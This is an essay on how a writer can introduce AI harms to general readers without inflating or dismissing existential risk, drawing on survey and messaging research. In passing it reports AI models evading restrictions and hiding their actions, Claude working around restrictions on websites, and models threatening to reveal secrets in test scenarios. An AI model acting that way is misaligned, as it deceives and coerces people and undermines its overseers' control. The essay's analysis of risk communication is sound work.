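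Finally, the evidence can change after an overview has allocated its pages. The 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published the following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved much stronger test results than any previous model. Bengio added a two-page note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the assessments were written, but the ten pages on loss of control did not change. The problem is larger for the 2026 edition, because it relies on evidence published before December 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks.

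## How to write an introduction that keeps existential risk in proportion

Templates and subject lists determined many of the proportions in the published overviews, but a writer who starts from scratch can choose them deliberately. She has to decide what to cover, how to group it, what comes first and how long each part should be. She also decides how to word probabilities, how to label the evidence and when the text will need checking.

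These decisions matter because a text can change readers' views in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other large-scale dangers of AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so taking the survey twice could explain part of the change. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little difference whether these described AI in human terms, such as "thinking". What a writer tells readers therefore probably matters more than whether the wording makes AI sound human.

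### Scope and grouping

A general introduction to AI harms should cover present-day, catastrophic and existential harms, or its writer should say at the start what she left out. Otherwise readers who find no section on bias may assume that bias no longer matters. The evidence for this effect is indirect. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, reports that people often neglect such events because they don't know about them or have never considered them. For a reader who has never thought about an AI takeover, leaving it out may have much the same effect as telling her it can't happen.

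The way harms are grouped can change how likely they seem. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for insurance that covered a hospital stay for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason". This makes no sense, since "any reason" includes every disease and accident, but specific causes are easier to imagine. A writer who divides existential risk into rogue AI, engineered pandemics and permanent dictatorship, but puts fraud, discrimination and deepfakes under "other harms", could make existential risk seem likelier in the same way. The opposite grouping would make present-day harms seem likelier. Describing both at about the same level of detail is safer.

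### What to put first

General readers will probably find it easier to start with harms that already have victims. Someone who has read about a health algorithm that wrongly used past spending as a measure of medical need understands much of what misalignment means. An introduction that opened with extinction would present its least familiar claim before readers had any examples to compare it with. This is an argument about teaching that the main experiment on AI messages did not test, because it examined the messages' themes, not their order.

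Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

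Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did consistently well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how persuasive any of them is. Existential risk could have come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.

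Trippenbach and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction, and they were looking for a campaign that would get the public to demand regulation. They recommend talking about jobs and children in the hope that the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing before release, would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that this might not happen, and that a campaign could produce only something as shallow as age limits for chatbots.

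This may be a sensible strategy for campaigners, but it is a bad way to divide up the space in an introduction. A message can move people because it concerns their family, which doesn't make the harm larger or more likely. A writer who followed the scores would give the least space to the danger that Trippenbach and colleagues consider among the most severe.

People's concerns can also change much faster than the risk does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, figures that researchers had been debating for years. The message tests are still useful for choosing an opening example, since a story about a job or a child may keep people reading.

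### Three ways to divide 5,000 words

Suppose a writer is planning a 5,000-word introduction for general readers. She sets aside 1,000 words for definitions, remedies and the dispute over emphasis, which leaves 4,000 for the harms. The table shows three defensible ways to divide those words.

| Section | By expected harm | By strength of evidence | By what readers need explained |
|---|---|---|---|
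| Definitions, remedies and the dispute | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 400 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Discrimination and unreliable advice | 400 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Jobs and emotional dependence | 500 | 900 | 600 |
| Catastrophic misuse, such as engineered pandemics | 900 | 400 | 700 |
| Existential risk | 1,800 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

**Dividing by expected harm** makes sense if the writer wants the space to reflect what is at stake. Applied strictly, it would leave almost nothing for the other harms, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies an expected toll of about 30 million deaths. The plan therefore guarantees each of the five harm sections 400 words and divides only the other 2,000 in proportion to expected harm. This leaves less room for detail about harms that readers could do something about this week, such as fraud.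 The division also depends heavily on the chance of extinction, which is disputed. If the writer put it at one in a million, the expected toll would fall to 8,000 deaths, and there would be little reason to give existential risk most of the extra words.

**Dividing by strength of evidence** suits a writer who wants readers to be able to check most of her claims. Reported losses, surveys of victims and court cases get the most room. But 300 words are too few to explain why a system might resist being switched off, so readers would learn that some experts fear extinction but not why. They might reasonably conclude that those experts have no argument.

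**Dividing the words by how much explanation readers need** gives fraud only 500, because most people immediately understand a scam that uses a cloned voice. Discrimination gets more, since few readers know how software can discriminate without using anyone's race. The 1,300 words on existential risk could include 150 for the definition, 450 for how people might lose control of AI, 150 for permanent concentration of power, 200 for what tests have found and 350 for likelihood and disagreement. Under this plan, the length of a topic doesn't reflect its importance. The writer also has to guess what readers already know, although she can test her guess by asking a few people to explain a draft back to her.

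An introduction should help readers understand the subject, so the third plan is best for a general audience. The writer should add a sentence explaining that some topics get more space because they are harder to explain, not necessarily because they are more important. Otherwise some readers will assume that the longest sections cover the most important topics.

### How to word the likelihood

Calling a risk that nobody can measure "very unlikely" can mislead, because people disagree about what the phrase means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, therefore gives such phrases fixed meanings. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists them. "Exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%, "very unlikely" below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%.

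Readers still misunderstand probability terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the phrases were meant to convey. In every sample, the public's interpretations were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Specialists can disagree just as much. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

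Putting the numerical range next to a probability phrase helps readers a lot. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each phrase meant. Without definitions, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. When the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase, the overlap was 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up when people moved the mouse over the phrase, helped much less.

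A writer needs numbers because the IPCC's phrases would be especially misleading for existential risk from AI. The AI specialists' median of 3% would count as "very unlikely", and readers would probably imagine something higher. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38% and a chance of one in a million, although the first is 3,800 times the second.

Writers can admit uncertainty by giving a numerical range and probably lose little of their readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed 1,122 people a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale of one to seven, average trust in the number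 was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop caused by the range was small, and it was statistically clear only when the researchers combined four experiments. When they tested 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust.

Those figures described the present or the past, but a figure for extinction is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both kinds during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 12 countries, more than 10,000 people read what share of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second experiment, 2,309 people in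 the UK read either the current number of deaths or a forecast for the following week. Adding a range had no clear effect on trust, and people trusted the forecast about as much as the current figure.

The top of the forecast range, 1,081 deaths a day, was about three times the bottom, 371. Estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because people disagree, and the experiments can't show how readers would react to that. Merging the estimates into a single range would also be misleading, because "between 0.38% and 3%" looks like the margin of error around a measurement. Writing "0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists" makes it clear that two groups disagree.

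*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against any use of these probabilities in public policy, partly because there is no base rate, but doesn't object to forecasting as academic work. An introduction can report the figures as the opinions of particular people without suggesting that a government should base a law on them. Leaving them out would do little good, because many readers have already seen "10%" or "20%" in the news.

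Each probability needs a description of the event, the period it covers and the type of average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which included one question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at any time, and another about the next 100 years. For the question without a deadline, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the same figures. "The average researcher" could refer to either figure, and the mean is about three times the median.

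### Making small probabilities mean something

Most people have little feeling for the difference between one chance in 300 and one in a million. In one survey, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different example probabilities. Either change could have caused the drop.

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people could use the probability of a serious accident to judge how safe different chemical plants were. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, including comparisons with risks they already have feelings about. Coin tosses are one simple way to put the AI estimates on a common scale.

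| Probability | About as likely as | Who gave it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One head | Paul Christiano, for an AI takeover if development continues as fast as possible |
| 3% | Five heads in a row | AI specialists in 2022, for extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 0.38% | Eight heads in a row | Superforecasters in 2022, for the same event |
| One in a million | 20 heads in a row | Toby Ord, for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in a century |

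A comparison with a familiar danger would also help, since a run of heads isn't frightening. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is roughly 1%, which lies between the two groups' estimates. The choice of comparison can bias readers, because 0.38% looks enormous next to the asteroid and trivial next to Christiano's coin flip. Giving one higher and one lower probability is fairer.

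A risk matrix is not always clearer than plain text, as Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues found in two experiments with 2,699 people (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). When each likelihood step was five times as likely as the last, it helped to label the steps 1, 5, 25 and so on, instead of 1, 2 and 3.

### Labels for the evidence

Readers also need to know whether a claim describes something that has happened, something researchers observed in a test, or something that follows from an argument. The labels "documented", "laboratory" and "theoretical" are enough for this. They should apply to individual claims, because there are usually several kinds of evidence about a single harm.

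| Label | Deepfakes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A fake video announced that an Irish presidential candidate had withdrawn | Claude worked around restrictions on real websites |
| Laboratory | People in a study recognised only about a tenth of unlabelled AI-generated videos | Models threatened to reveal secrets in fictional companies |
| Theoretical | Deepfakes could make rational public debate nearly impossible | A superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction |

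People tend to assume that evidence is good unless a label says otherwise. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective than people who saw no label. A "high quality" label made no clear difference compared with no label, so people who saw no label had apparently assumed the evidence was strong.

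A writer who puts an unlabelled claim about superintelligence next to the FBI's fraud figures could make the two seem equally well established. Labelling the claim "theoretical" will probably make some readers take it less seriously, which is reasonable if they had assumed someone had observed it. But "theoretical" describes the evidence and doesn't mean "improbable". The writer should explain this once, or readers will take the label as a dismissal.

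### When to check the text again

The definition of existential risk should last for decades, but a sentence about what AI agents can do may be wrong within six months. At METR's latest rate, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete would roughly triple in that time.

The writer should give a date after which readers ought to look for newer evidence. Without one, somebody reading in 2028 that "current systems" cannot escape human control won't know which systems the writer meant. This advice rests more on common sense than on experiments, but the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report shows why it's needed, since a new model made it out of date before publication. Six months is a reasonable interval for claims about capabilities, and a year for fraud statistics, which the FBI publishes annually.

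### One paragraph, written three ways

The following paragraph of about 120 words could open the section on existential risk:

> Some researchers fear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This could happen through loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Such a loss of control has never happened, and the case for it rests mainly on theory, but some models have evaded restrictions in tests and hidden what they did. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave about 3%. Some experts expect people to catch failures in time, while others fear a takeover within a few years. Readers should look for newer evidence after June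 2027.

An alarmist might write:

> Scientists warn that AI is going to wipe out humanity. Superintelligent machines will turn on us, and nobody will be able to stop them. The process has already begun. AI systems are lying, cheating and breaking out of the laboratory. Experts put the chance that we all die at 10%, 20% or even 50%. Anyone who disagrees is in denial or in the pay of the industry. We are almost out of time.

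A dismissive writer might prefer this:

> Some technology executives claim that AI could destroy humanity. The idea comes from science fiction, in which robots decide to kill their makers. This has never happened. Chatbots are just software, and they only do what people tell them. There is no scientific basis for putting a number on the danger. Serious experts worry about real problems such as bias and fraud. Nobody needs to think about this one any further.

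The proportionate version opens by attributing the fear to some researchers and defining the catastrophe broadly enough to include a permanent dictatorship. The alarmist version presents a possibility as a prediction and implies that scientists agree on it. The dismissive version mentions only executives, leaving out people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who have no AI product to sell.

In the proportionate version, the sentence on how an existential catastrophe might happen explains that AI systems could end up with goals nobody intended. The other two writers describe robots that want to kill people, one to frighten readers and the other to make the idea look silly.

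A dismissive writer accurately describes what has happened so far but treats it as settling the question of existential risk. A writer who keeps the risk in proportion adds that the case for it is mainly theoretical, so readers know what kind of evidence to expect. An alarmist writer treats small incidents as the start of a takeover, though nobody has shown that they are.

**The alarmist sentence on how AI systems behave** is partly true, since models have broken out of test environments, but it leaves out that the companies noticed and added safeguards. The dismissive writer's claim is false, because Claude worked around restrictions that people had placed on it.

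The introductions differ most in the sentence on likelihood. The alarmist picks only high figures, gives no dates, and presents Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover as the chance that everyone dies. The dismissive writer is right that the estimates are not measurements, but gives no number, so readers may assume the risk is zero. The proportionate writer compares two groups that answered the same question. However, their answers date from 2022, before most of the recent progress, which is another reason to give the year.

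In **the sentence on disagreement**, the proportionate writer states what each side expects. The alarmist writer attacks the motives of everyone who disagrees, and the dismissive writer treats only the experts who share his priorities as serious.

The proportionate version ends by giving readers a date on which to reconsider. The alarmist asks them to panic, and the dismissive writer tells them to stop thinking about a subject on which the evidence is changing quickly.

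The alarmist version might still persuade more people. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave people in the UK either a persuasive text about nuclear power or a balanced one that covered risks as well as benefits and disclosed the uncertainties. Readers of the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly but trusted the text less. In a similar experiment on Covid-19 vaccines, readers trusted the two texts about equally overall, but people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced one more. Many readers of an introduction to AI harms will doubt that extinction is worth discussing, and they would probably be the first to distrust the alarmist version.
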